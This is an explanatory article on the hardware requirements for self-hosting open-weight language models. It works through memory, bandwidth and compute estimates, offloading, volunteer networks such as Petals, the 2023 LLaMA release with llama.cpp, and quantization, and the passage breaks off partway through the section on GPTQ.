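# Hardware requirements for self-hosting capable open-weight models

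## What a computer needs to run a language model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. The download consists almost entirely of these numbers, with a short description of how to combine them. Self-hosting means running the model on hardware the user owns or rents, instead of through the provider's service. People self-host to keep data private, to avoid paying by use, to modify the model, or to work without a provider that can monitor them, refuse their requests or cut off their access. The download is usually free, so the main obstacle is hardware.

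A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. To produce one token, the computer passes a numerical representation of the text so far through a stack of layers, multiplying it by each layer's parameters. The last layer yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits much of each layer into many "experts". For each token, it uses only a few experts, plus some layers that all tokens share. The parameters it uses for one token are its active parameters.

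A computer runs a language model in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. According to Eric Schreiber of the German company Aleph Alpha, prefill determines how long the user waits for the first token, and decoding determines how fast the rest appear.

Both stages depend on the same three resources. Memory capacity determines whether the model can run at all. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the processor can read from its memory, mostly determines decoding speed, while arithmetic speed mostly determines prefill speed. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) adds synchronization, the time chips lose waiting for each other, but this matters only when a model spans more than one device.

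Simple formulas give usable estimates of these requirements, and we can test them on Qwen 3.8 27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2026. It is small enough to run on some home computers and capable enough to justify the effort. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the Qwen team reports scores of 61.7 for it and 53.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though the two were tested with different set-ups.

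### Memory capacity

The weights come first:

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight / 8

Bits per weight is the average number of bits used to store each parameter, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Qwen publishes the model in BF16, a 16-bit format, so the weights take up 27 billion × 16 / 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat but shrinks the weights to 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

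Real files are larger than that. *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, by the hobbyist bartowski, offers the model in about thirty sizes. The 16-bit version takes 54.66 GB, which implies about 27.3 billion parameters. The 8-bit version takes 29.12 GB and the recommended 4-bit version 17.77 GB, or roughly 8.5 and 5.2 bits per weight. The extra bits come from the scale factors that quantization adds for each small group of weights and from parts of the model that the format keeps at higher precision. An estimate that assumes 4 bits per weight therefore needs about a quarter added.

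The second large item is the KV cache. Most language models relate each new token to the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, which needs two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", for every earlier token in every attention layer. Recomputing them for each new token would be wasteful, so the software keeps them in memory. For standard attention:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

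The factor of 2 is there because both a key and a value are stored. Only layers that use standard attention count. Each of these layers keeps several sets of keys and values, called key-value heads, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Each number takes 2 bytes at 16 bits. The token count includes both the prompt and the answer so far.

Newer designs such as Qwen 3.8 27B need much less memory for the key-value cache than older ones. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 use a form of linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a state of fixed size (under 0.2 GB for all 48 layers together). In each full-attention layer, 24 query heads share 4 key-value heads. With a head dimension of 256, each token takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, so a context of 65,536 tokens needs 4.3 GB. The cache would take 17 GB if all 64 layers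 used full attention, and 103 GB, nearly twice the size of the weights, if each query head also had its own keys and values.

So the estimate for the 16-bit model at this context is 54.7 + 4.3 = 59 GB. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports up to 68 GB in use. Apple does not break this figure down, but user benchmarks of closely related models on a Mac with Apple's M5 Max chip largely explain it. In oMLX's *Qwen3.6-27B*, memory use rises by 13 GB, from 28.3 GB at about 1,000 tokens to 41.4 GB at 65,536. In oMLX's *Qwen3.5-27B*, it rises by 11 GB over the same range. Adding these increases to the 16-bit weights gives 66 to 68 GB, which is consistent with Apple's figure. The KV cache accounts for only about a third of the growth, so something else must also grow with the context.

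The most likely explanation for the missing 9 GB is temporary working space during prefill. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, and good software does this in small pieces without storing the full table of comparisons. A developer who posts as johntdavies reported, while testing a different model, that MLX, Apple's software for running models, does this only for head dimensions up to 128. At 256, it stores the whole table. If the same happens with Qwen 3.8 27B, a program that processes the prompt 2,048 tokens at a time would need 24 × 2,048 × 65,536 × 2 bytes, or 6.4 GB, for the last block alone, which would account for most of the missing memory. This explanation is inferred from another model's behaviour and has not been measured, but it suggests why two programs can need quite different amounts of memory for the same model and prompt.

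Whether a version of a model fits on a graphics card depends on the card's own fast memory, called VRAM. On computers with unified memory, where the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool, most of the pool counts. bartowski advises choosing a file 1 to 2 GB smaller than the VRAM, which means 30 to 31 GB for a 32 GB card.

| Version of Qwen 3.8 27B | Weights by formula | Actual file | File plus KV cache at 65,536 tokens | On a 32 GB card |
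|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 54 GB | 54.7 GB | 59.0 GB | does not fit |
| 8-bit | 27 GB | 29.1 GB | 33.4 GB | fits with short contexts |
| 6-bit | 20.3 GB | 23.5 GB | 27.8 GB | fits |
| 4-bit | 13.5 GB | 17.8 GB | 22.1 GB | fits with room to spare |

The 8-bit version barely fits on a 32 GB card. It leaves a little under 3 GB, enough for a context of perhaps 16,000 tokens and a small reserve. Card makers count in binary gigabytes, so the card holds about 34 GB in the units used for files, which gives some slack. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide from a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models, lists the memory requirement as 31 GB for 8 bits and 17 to 19 GB for 4 bits. With a 16-bit cache, even the 4-bit version cannot use the model's full native context of 262,144 tokens on this card, because the cache alone would take 17 GB.

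These figures are minimums for software that wastes little memory, so a buyer needs some margin above them. In the forum thread *How to understand OOM and foresee memory usage*, the owner of a 32 GB card describes loading a 4-bit version of the earlier Qwen 3.6 27B into vLLM, a program designed for serving many users. The model occupied about 24 GB, and the program ran out of memory with a context of only 16,000 tokens. That is about 7 bits per parameter, so either much of the file was not at 4 bits or the program had also set aside buffers.

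### Memory bandwidth

During decoding, the processor has to fetch all the active weights from memory to compute a single token, and then fetch them all again for the next. It does very little with each one. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) counts two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Modern chips can do arithmetic far faster than they can read memory, so for most of the time the arithmetic units stand idle. Hence the ceiling for one user:

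tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

To generate each token, the processor must read the active weights and the KV cache. Apple's M5 Ultra chip has a bandwidth of 1,200 GB/s. Dividing this by the 16-bit model's 54 GB gives a ceiling of about 22 tokens per second with a short context. With 65,536 tokens of context, the processor must also read 4.3 GB of cache per token, which lowers the ceiling to about 20. Quantization reduces the memory the model needs and raises the ceiling to 41 tokens per second at 8 bits and 68 at 4 bits.

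User benchmarks of the two older Qwen models isolate the effect of using fewer bits per weight. Judging by their memory use, one ran at about 8 bits and the other at about 4, on the same type of chip. With about 1,000 tokens of context, the 8-bit model wrote 18.2 tokens per second and the 4-bit model wrote 32.7. With 65,536 tokens, their prefill speeds were almost the same, at 587 and 579 tokens per second. Using fewer bits reduced the number of bytes the chip had to read, but not the number of multiplications.

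Real speeds fall short of the ceiling, sometimes far short. Memory rarely delivers its rated bandwidth, and a chip may slow down when it gets hot. The software also has to start hundreds of small operations for each token, and quantized weights need unpacking before use. This overhead takes up a larger share of the time as the model shrinks, because the time spent reading falls and the overhead does not. Measurements in *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) show this on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of VRAM and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. A model with 8 billion parameters has a ceiling of about 112 tokens per second at 16 bits, and its measured speed was 92, about 80% of the ceiling. At 4 bits, the measured speed was 151. If the 4-bit model takes up 5.6 GB, as a comparable version did in Apple's tests, its ceiling is about 320, and the card reached less than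 half of that.

Software accounts for a good part of such gaps. Javat and Kazakov ran the same 4-bit model on the same card through an older component of Nvidia's software and got 93 tokens per second, no faster than at 16 bits. There is a similar pattern with long contexts. In the 8-bit benchmark, lengthening the context from 1,000 to 65,536 tokens lowered the decoding speed from 18.2 to 15.5 tokens per second, almost exactly the drop expected from the extra cache reading. In the 4-bit benchmark, which used an earlier release of the program, the speed fell from 32.7 to 20.1, although the formula predicts about 25.

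Generation can exceed this ceiling if each pass through the weights yields more than one token, because the ceiling only limits how often the processor can make those passes. Qwen trained the 27B model with extra layers that predict several tokens ahead. The main model then checks these predictions together in a single pass and keeps those consistent with its own. bartowski's files include these layers. The speedup depends on how predictable the text is.

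A language model slows down drastically if its weights don't all fit in the graphics card's own memory (VRAM). The link between the card and the computer's ordinary memory typically carries 32 to 64 GB/s, a small fraction of VRAM's bandwidth.

### Arithmetic speed

Prefill reverses the balance. All the tokens of the prompt go through a layer together, so each weight that the processor fetches serves hundreds or thousands of tokens before the next one is due. For Alibaba's Qwen3, according to *FengHuang* (2025), decoding needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill does. The estimate for the wait is:

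prefill time in seconds ≈ 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens / usable operations per second

The 2 again stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight. The formula uses usable speed because chips seldom sustain the speed on their data sheets. For Qwen 3.8 27B and a prompt of 65,536 tokens, the numerator is 2 × 27 billion × 65,536, or about 3.5 quadrillion operations. The M5 Max took 112 seconds to process a prompt of that length with the 8-bit model of the same size, which implies about 32 trillion usable operations per second. With a long document, a user can therefore wait nearly two minutes for the first word of an answer, even on a machine that then writes at a comfortable reading pace. This delay occurs constantly when agents work through large code bases.

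The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens, whose number grows with the square of the prompt length. They add 2% to the work in the worked example from *Inference Arithmetic*, which uses a model with 69 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,024 tokens. For Qwen 3.8 27B at 65,536 tokens, they add about a quarter, even though three in four layers avoid them. This is partly why the M5 Max processed 861 tokens per second with a 4,000-token prompt and 587 with the long one.

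The roofline model combines the two limits. A step takes either its operations divided by the arithmetic speed or its bytes divided by the bandwidth, whichever is longer. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, and bandwidth usually limits decoding. In simulations of a data-centre chip, however, *SPAD* (2025) finds that bandwidth limits prefill when prompts are very short, such as 64 tokens, because too few tokens share each weight. Very long prompts also shift prefill towards the bandwidth limit, because attention puts more load on memory.

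Comparing Apple's M4 and M5 laptops is one way to check how memory bandwidth and computing power each affect speed. The M5 has 28% more bandwidth than the M4 and adds dedicated units for matrix multiplication. In Apple's tests on several models, decoding was 19 to 27% faster on the M5, and the first token arrived three to four times sooner.

### Total and active parameters

The formulas for a dense model all use its parameter count, while those for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model use either total or active parameters. Total parameters determine the memory capacity required, because any expert may be needed for the next token and all of them have to be in memory. Active parameters determine the bytes read and operations done per token, because only the chosen experts are used to compute it.

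Apple's laptop tests included two 4-bit Qwen models, a dense model with 14 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active.

| | Dense, 14B | MoE, 30B total, 3B active |
|---|---|---|
| Weights by formula | 7 GB | 15 GB |
| Memory in use, measured | 9.2 GB | 17.3 GB |
| Weights read per token, by formula | 7 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Decoding ceiling at the M5's 153 GB/s | 22 tokens/s | 102 tokens/s |
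| Time to first token, 4,096-token prompt, measured | under 10 s | under 3 s |

The MoE model needs almost twice the memory, but its ceiling on generation speed is more than four times as high. Its advantage in prefill looks somewhat smaller than the 14-to-3 ratio of active parameters would suggest, although Apple's rounded times don't allow an exact comparison. *FengHuang* gives a reason to expect this, because it finds that sparser models push prefill towards the bandwidth limit. Each expert processes only some of the prompt's tokens, so the processor does less computation with each weight it fetches.

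For very large sparse models, enough memory capacity is harder to find than enough bandwidth. Muse Spark Open, an MoE model with 816 billion parameters, takes up about 493 GB in a 4-bit format, which is too much for a single 512 GB Mac once working memory is added. But only 42 billion of its parameters are active, so the computer reads only about 25 GB per token. At 1.2 TB/s, its ceiling would be 47 tokens per second, twice that of the 16-bit Qwen 3.8 27B, if any one machine with that bandwidth could hold it.

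### Serving many users

Everything so far concerns one user, and that is the least efficient way to run a model. When several people send requests at once, the software can group them in a batch, fetch each weight once, and use it for everybody's next token. The weights are shared, but, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* points out, every user brings a separate KV cache. *Inference Arithmetic* puts this into a formula:

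time per decoding step = (weights + users × KV cache per user) / bandwidth

Each step generates one token for every user. If eight users share the 16-bit Qwen 3.8 27B at 1.2 TB/s, each with 8,192 tokens of context (0.54 GB of cache), a step reads 59 GB, compared with 55 GB for a single user. The maximum speed for each user falls from about 22 to 20 tokens per second, while the maximum total rises to 163. If each user has 65,536 tokens of context, the caches come to 34 GB and the total drops to 108. Because each user adds a cache to read, attention stays limited by bandwidth however large the batch, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Each added user also takes up memory, so the computer can run out of memory before it becomes too slow.

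For the weights, the gain from processing more tokens per step lasts until the arithmetic units are fully busy. *How fast can an LLM go?* puts this threshold at about 295 tokens per step for a model stored at one byte per parameter, on data-centre hardware with 3,958 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 6.7 TB/s. By that estimate, a single user decoding one token at a time uses around 0.3% of the hardware's arithmetic capacity.

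A processor can generate far more tokens in total when many users share it. In Unsloth's measurements of Qwen 3.8 27B at 16 bits on an Nvidia B200 data-centre processor, a single user got 89.8 tokens per second. With 64 users, each got 47.6, but the processor produced 3,048 in total, 34 times as many. This sharing accounts for much of the difference in cost per token between a commercial service and a computer at home.

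Home machines gain less from batching. On the M5 Max, running eight simultaneous requests to the 4-bit Qwen 3.5 27B raised total output only from 32.7 to 82.6 tokens per second. The machine could process prompts at 880 tokens per second, so it had spare computing capacity, and the software was probably the bottleneck.

MoE models also lose part of their speed advantage when they process many users' tokens in a batch. Different tokens use different experts, so the computer may have to read most of the model at each step, with each expert processing only a few tokens. *Transformer Inference* puts the batch size needed for efficient use at E/k times that of a dense model, where E is the number of experts and k is the number chosen for each token. With 8 experts chosen out of 128, the batch must be 16 times as large. A provider with thousands of customers can fill such a batch, but someone at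 home cannot. A lone user still gets the full gain in speed, because the computer reads only the few experts that each token needs.

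## 2022: Server-sized models, offloading and volunteer networks

In 2022, running a capable language model required a server. The largest open-weight models were about the size of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had set the standard two years earlier. According to *OPT* (2022), Meta AI released OPT-175B on 3 May under a licence that prohibited commercial use. *BLOOM* (2022) describes the 176-billion-parameter model that followed from BigScience, an international research project.

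Both models are dense. At 16 bits, BLOOM's weights take 176 billion × 2 bytes, or 352 GB. Nvidia's A100, the leading data-centre processor of the time, had at most 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need five of them. The KV cache takes more memory on top of that. For each token, OPT-175B stores 12,288 numbers for keys and as many for values in each of its 96 layers, which comes to 2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes, or 4.7 MB. That is 72 times what Qwen 3.8 27B needs. A text of 2,048 tokens takes 9.7 GB, so five A100s have room for about five such texts beside the weights.

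Home computers fell far short of this. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Petals* that running BLOOM would take 44 gaming cards with 8 GB each at 16 bits, or 22 at 8 bits. Anyone without a server could either keep most of the model in cheaper memory and load it onto one card piece by piece, or borrow other people's cards.

### Offloading and FlexGen

Offloading keeps the parameters in ordinary memory or on disk. The program copies a layer to the graphics card, the card computes with it, and the next layer takes its place. Because BLOOM is dense, all 176 GB of its 8-bit weights have to cross the link to the card for every token. That takes at least 5.5 seconds at 32 GB/s, the fastest link the Petals team considered. The 2022 Petals paper gives a minimum of 22 seconds if the weights are read from a solid-state drive. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language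 Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports that real software took about 20 seconds per token with an A100 and the weights in ordinary memory, well above the 5.5-second minimum.

The remedy is to get more work out of each copy of a layer. Sheng, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *FlexGen*, ran OPT-175B this way on a single Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre card with 16 GB of VRAM, in a rented machine with 208 GB of ordinary memory and a 1.5 TB drive. Earlier programs generated all the tokens for one small batch of prompts before starting the next batch, and fetched the whole model again for every token. FlexGen takes a large block of prompts, divides it into batches that fit on the card, and works through the model like this:

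1. The card runs one batch through the current layer.
2. Meanwhile, the program fetches weights for the next layer, loads the KV cache of the next batch and puts away the cache of the previous one.
3. Once every batch has passed through the layer, the card moves on to the next layer.
4. After the last layer, every prompt in the block has gained one token, and the cycle starts again.

The number of prompts in a block depends on how many KV caches the machine can store. An optimizer sets what share of the weights, caches and intermediate results goes to VRAM, RAM and disk. If a cache is in RAM, the CPU can do the attention comparisons. The CPU is much slower than the GPU, but moving the cache to the GPU would take longer.

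Sheng and colleagues tested 512-token prompts with 32-token answers. With 256 prompts in a block, FlexGen generated 0.69 tokens per second in total. Two older offloading programs reached only 0.01, because they ran out of memory beyond two prompts. Quantizing both the weights and the cache to 4 bits raised FlexGen's speed to 1.12 tokens per second with 144 prompts, and lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by only 0.2 percentage points. By the formulas above, the 4-bit weights take about 88 GB and the 144 caches about 92 GB, before scale factors, so everything fits in the 208 GB of ordinary memory and the slow disk is no longer needed.

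These speeds are totals for the whole block. At 1.12 tokens per second, 144 answers of 32 tokens take 69 minutes, and all finish together. Each user would see a new token roughly every two minutes, which is too slow for conversation but acceptable for labelling many documents overnight. Sheng and colleagues used the method to test a 30-billion-parameter model on seven parts of a standard benchmark in 21 hours.

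As in any batch, the growing caches limit the gain from larger blocks. When Sheng and colleagues timed the steps separately, decoding took 11,315 seconds, including 3,047 seconds reading weights and 7,046 reading caches. Offloading became more attractive for single users in 2025, with MoE models whose experts can be kept in ordinary memory.

### How Petals works

Petals, the volunteer network that Borzunov and colleagues built, uses pipeline parallelism. Each volunteer's computer, called a server, holds a group of consecutive layers, and the servers work in turn. The user's computer, called the client, holds only the table that converts tokens to lists of numbers and back. For BLOOM, this table has 3.6 billion parameters, so the client needs 12 GB of ordinary memory but no graphics card.

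Servers list which layers they hold and how fast they run in a directory that the participants maintain without a central computer. The client uses this directory to search for the chain of servers that covers every layer in the least total time. It estimates that time by measuring the network delay to each server and adding the expected computing time. The client keeps searching in the background in case the network changes.

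For each new token, the client sends a list of numbers to the first server, which runs its layers and passes the result on. The last server returns its result to the client, which picks the next token. For BLOOM, the list has 14,336 numbers, or 28 KiB at 16 bits, and Petals halves that by sending 8-bit values. The messages stay small because each server keeps the KV cache for its own layers, so the client and servers don't have to resend data for earlier tokens.

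If a server disconnects, its cache is lost, so the client keeps a copy of all the inputs to each server. It sends these in one go to a replacement server, which rebuilds the cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this in 2023 on a smaller BLOOM model with 7.1 billion parameters, making one transfer in a thousand fail. Over 1,024 tokens, their method ran at 7.8 steps per second, compared with 0.5 when starting again after each failure. When nothing failed, the method reduced speed by about a third.

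Servers also have to cover layers that others leave unserved. Each server periodically checks whether switching to different layers would raise the network's total throughput by at least 20%, and switches if it would. In a simulation with 206 servers joining and leaving, the network lacked a complete model most of the time when servers chose their layers at random.

The measured speeds for one user of BLOOM, with 8-bit weights and 128 tokens of text, were:

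| Set-up | Network | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 A100s in one machine | internal link | 2.46 |
| 3 servers with an A100 each | 1 Gbit/s, under 5 ms round trip | 1.71 |
| Same 3 servers | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.66 |
| Same 3 servers | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 1.23 |
| 12 smaller simulated servers | 100 Mbit/s, under 5 ms | 1.24 |
| Same 12 servers | 100 Mbit/s, 100 ms | 0.57 |
| 14 real servers in Europe and North America | 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s | 0.83 |
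| Offloading to one card, theoretical best | none | 0.18 |

The 14 real servers were personal and university machines, mostly with gaming cards. They ran the model more than four times as fast as the best possible offloading. Willison's January 2023 blog post *Petals* reports an early outside trial in which he ran BLOOM from a free online notebook after downloading 8 GB of the 352 GB model.

### Why delay limits a single user

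Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, give a formula for the time that each hop between machines takes:

time per hop = network delay + (requests × bytes per request) / bandwidth

For one user of BLOOM, the second term hardly matters, because sending 14 KiB at 100 Mbit/s takes about 1.1 ms. A round trip of 100 ms means a one-way delay of about 50 ms. With three servers, each token makes four one-way trips, counting the first from the client and the last back to it, so delay should add about 200 ms per token. This is close to the result in the table, where the longer delay lowered speed from 1.66 to 1.23 tokens per second, adding 211 ms per token. Cutting the bandwidth to a tenth added only 18 ms.

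Faster graphics cards can't remove this delay. Even if the three servers computed instantly, four trips of 50 ms would cap the speed at 5 tokens per second. With BLOOM spread over 22 gaming cards, 23 trips would cap it at 0.9 tokens per second.

Bandwidth matters again when more data moves at once. A 2,000-token prompt for BLOOM is 29 MB even after compression and takes 2.3 seconds per hop at 100 Mbit/s. Batching requests also increases the data sent per hop. Chen and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model for 32 requests at a time on three RTX 5090 cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Each hop carried 416 KB, and the network took up 57% of the time, compared with 18% inside a data centre.

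So pooling loses its advantage in bulk work. In Sheng and colleagues' comparison on OPT-175B, a single T4 running FlexGen produced 0.69 tokens per second, while a Petals network of 24 T4s produced 0.08 per card over a good connection and 0.01 over a slow one.

Speculative decoding can get more from each trip. It works like Qwen's multi-token prediction, except that a separate small model, here on the client, drafts the tokens. For a lone user, this means sending a little more data in fewer trips. With 32 requests and many drafts for each, the extra data can add more time than the fewer trips save, and Chen and colleagues' software, BloomBee, switched the technique off at 500 Mbit/s and below in their main tests.

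### Pooling from 2023 to 2026

Later systems mostly try to send each token through fewer machines. BloomBee offloads the KV cache to ordinary memory, which frees enough VRAM to run the 30-billion-parameter model on two cards instead of three. On a 20 Mbit/s connection, dropping one machine raised throughput by about a fifth. At the $0.56 per card-hour that Chen and colleagues assume, this costs about $6.65 per million tokens. They intend it for work that can wait, such as processing large sets of documents.

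Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, criticize Petals for having no overall plan, so slow participants hold back everyone else. Their scheduler first places the layers so that each copy of the model spans as few machines as possible, preferably in one region. It then picks a path for each request using delay measurements that the machines refresh every second or two. On seven RTX 5090 and 4090 machines, Parallax completed up to 0.40 requests per second with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system. But these machines were in data centres with an average delay of 10 ms between them, so the test shows little about volunteers' home connections. Gradient released version 0.0.1 of the Parallax software in October 2025.

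Delay is even lower when all the machines are in one home. In *Prima.cpp*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) connected a Mac, a laptop, a desktop and a phone over Wi-Fi with delays of 3 to 7 ms. Together the devices had 37 GiB of free memory, too little for a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters, so part of the model stayed on disk. The devices form a ring, and each token goes round it several times. On each pass, a device runs a few layers, then loads its next few from disk while the others work. The 70-billion-parameter model took 674 ms per token, or 1.5 tokens per second, compared with 10 seconds per token on the desktop alone. A 32-billion-parameter model reached 26 tokens per second with speculative decoding. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, the scheduler used only the desktop, because sharing the work would have been slower.

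Li and colleagues also show why such pools avoid tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across the devices. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it would need 160 exchanges per token at about 150 ms each over their Wi-Fi, or about 24 seconds per token.

Mesh LLM, a project active in 2026, pools spare graphics cards without a coordinator. McKelvey (2026), writing for a company whose networking software Mesh LLM uses, says the pool runs a model on the user's own machine if it fits, and otherwise passes the request to another machine or splits the model. Mesh LLM divides dense models by layers and MoE models by experts, and the project says machines exchange no traffic while an MoE model runs. Presumably each machine then chooses only among the experts it holds, which could change the answers. The demonstration in mesh-llm's *Pool GPUs to run larger models* shares an 18 GB model between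 machines with 103 GB and 52 GB, although either could hold it alone.

It is hard to find evidence that any volunteer network now serves a very large model to many people. Petals still advertises Llama 2 70B, Falcon and BLOOM, all from 2023 or earlier. A copy of its documentation on RepoMind includes instructions for hosting Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, but the speed it gives, up to 6 tokens per second, is for Llama 2 70B. In August 2026, *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* still summed up Petals by its original result of about one step per second with BLOOM.

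Current models would run slowly on a volunteer network. Muse Spark Open takes up about 493 GB at 4 bits, so it needs roughly 16 gaming cards with 32 GB each. If each card is in a different home, each token requires 17 network trips. At 50 ms per trip, that limits speed to 1.2 tokens per second, even before counting computing time. The model's sparse design doesn't reduce the number of trips, because the layers are split across the machines and every token has to pass through all of them.

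### Privacy, dishonest servers and incentives

Users of a volunteer network also have to trust strangers. Borzunov and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the servers holding the first layers can reconstruct a user's text from the numbers they receive. They advise people with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or to set up a private network. Either option protects the data but excludes most of the volunteers. They also point to cryptographic methods and protected hardware as future solutions. OpenHydra, a project inspired by Petals, claims that no participant sees a full query and that the overhead is 0.02%.

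A server can also return wrong results, by accident or on purpose. In 2022, Borzunov and colleagues proposed that servers put down a deposit and publish a fingerprint of each input and output, so that anyone who catches a false result can claim the deposit. In a 2023 paper, they instead suggested using checkers that send test requests disguised as ordinary ones and ban servers that fail. Both schemes punish cheating after the fact, so a user may still receive a wrong answer. Users can protect themselves by sending each request through separate chains of servers and comparing the results, but this at least doubles the computing needed for each token.

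Petals users don't have to contribute a graphics card, so demand can easily exceed supply. To encourage volunteers, the network offered to display the names of those who host ten or more layers. Borzunov and colleagues also suggested giving volunteers points to spend on faster service, and OpenHydra adds a token economy for the same purpose. But rewards worsen the problem of dishonest servers, because a volunteer who earns points for each request can profit by returning made-up numbers instead of doing the computation.

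## 2023: LLaMA on a laptop and the methods of quantization

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of dense models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The models were small for their time, but Meta had trained them for unusually long. It reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, but on 3 March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, and that Meta defended its release policy while conceding that some people had tried to get around the approval process.

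On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published a program for running the model on a MacBook with 4-bit weights. Gerganov's notes for *llama.cpp* (2023) describe it as the work of one evening. In the sample run, the 7-billion-parameter model took up 4,017 MB, plus 512 MB for the KV cache. It generated a token every 54.5 milliseconds, or 18 per second, on the laptop's CPU. This speed required reading about 77 GB of weights per second, which the memory in Apple's better laptops could supply. The text typically became incoherent after 30 to 40 tokens. Gerganov did not yet know how much quantization reduced its quality, and suspected mistakes in the code that converts text to tokens.

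Others had it running on their own machines within hours. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison describes running the 7-billion-parameter model that night and the 13-billion one the next morning, from files of 4 GB and just under 8 GB. He had expected to wait a few more years to run a GPT-3-class model on a personal machine. By 13 March, one user had the smallest model running on a Raspberry Pi with 4 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds per token, and another had it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. The Raspberry Pi was slow because the file did not fit in its memory and it had to keep reloading weights from storage.

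Using a smaller model saved more memory than quantization did, although quantization got much of the credit. GPT-3's weights take about 350 GB at 16 bits, while those of LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version take 26 GB, a 13-fold reduction. Quantizing LLaMA's weights to 4 bits brought that to just under 8 GB, a further reduction of a little over threefold. Most laptops needed this second reduction because they had less than 26 GB of memory. The comparison with GPT-3 also makes LLaMA look somewhat better than it was, because it is based on benchmarks and Meta had not trained the model to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

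The episode changed how people in the industry thought about hardware. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published a leaked memo in which a Google researcher wrote that experimenting with language models now took only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". The memo argued that open models would overtake closed ones, but Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it. In the *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023), the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta whether it had a policy of limiting access to models above a certain number of parameters. Such a limit would be hard to set, since a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters had just matched a model with 175 billion.

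### Rounding a block of weights

Gerganov's program used post-training quantization, which converts a finished model to fewer bits without training it again. The simplest method divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale, s. The program stores each weight w as a whole number q and later restores an approximation of it:

q = round(w / s)

restored weight = s × q

Four bits can represent 16 values. In the following example, each weight in a block of eight becomes a whole number from −7 to 7. The largest weight is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

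| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.33 | 0.70 | 0.04 | −0.21 | 0.48 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Stored number | 1 | −3 | 7 | 0 | −2 | 5 | −1 | 3 |
| Restored weight | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Error | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 |

The average error is 0.02, and no error can exceed half the scale, or 0.05. A single large weight can make the whole block much less accurate. If the third weight were 2.10 instead of 0.70, the scale would have to be 0.3, the average error would rise to 0.065, and three of the other seven weights would round to zero.

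Smaller blocks limit this damage because an outlier affects fewer neighbours, but they need more scales. A 4-bit format takes 4.5 bits per weight with a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, and would take 6 with one for every 8. Gerganov's first format seems to have been less compact than today's. The dimensions in the sample run imply 6.74 billion parameters, so a file of 4,017 binary megabytes has 5.0 bits per weight, which is what a 32-bit scale for every 32 weights would give.

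Removing one bit roughly doubles the typical error. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, derives this from the spacing of the available values. With one bit fewer, the steps between values are twice as wide, so the average squared error is four times as large. Going from 8 bits to 7 therefore adds very little error, while going from 3 to 2 doubles an error that is already large.

### GPTQ

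Plain rounding treats every weight separately, but a model's output depends on sums of many weights multiplied by their inputs. An error in one weight does no harm if an error in another cancels it. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, had built a method on this idea a few months before the leak. It runs a small sample of text, the calibration text, through the model and records the inputs X that reach each layer. For a layer with weights W, it then looks for quantized weights Ŵ that make the difference in the layer's output as small as possible:

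minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖²

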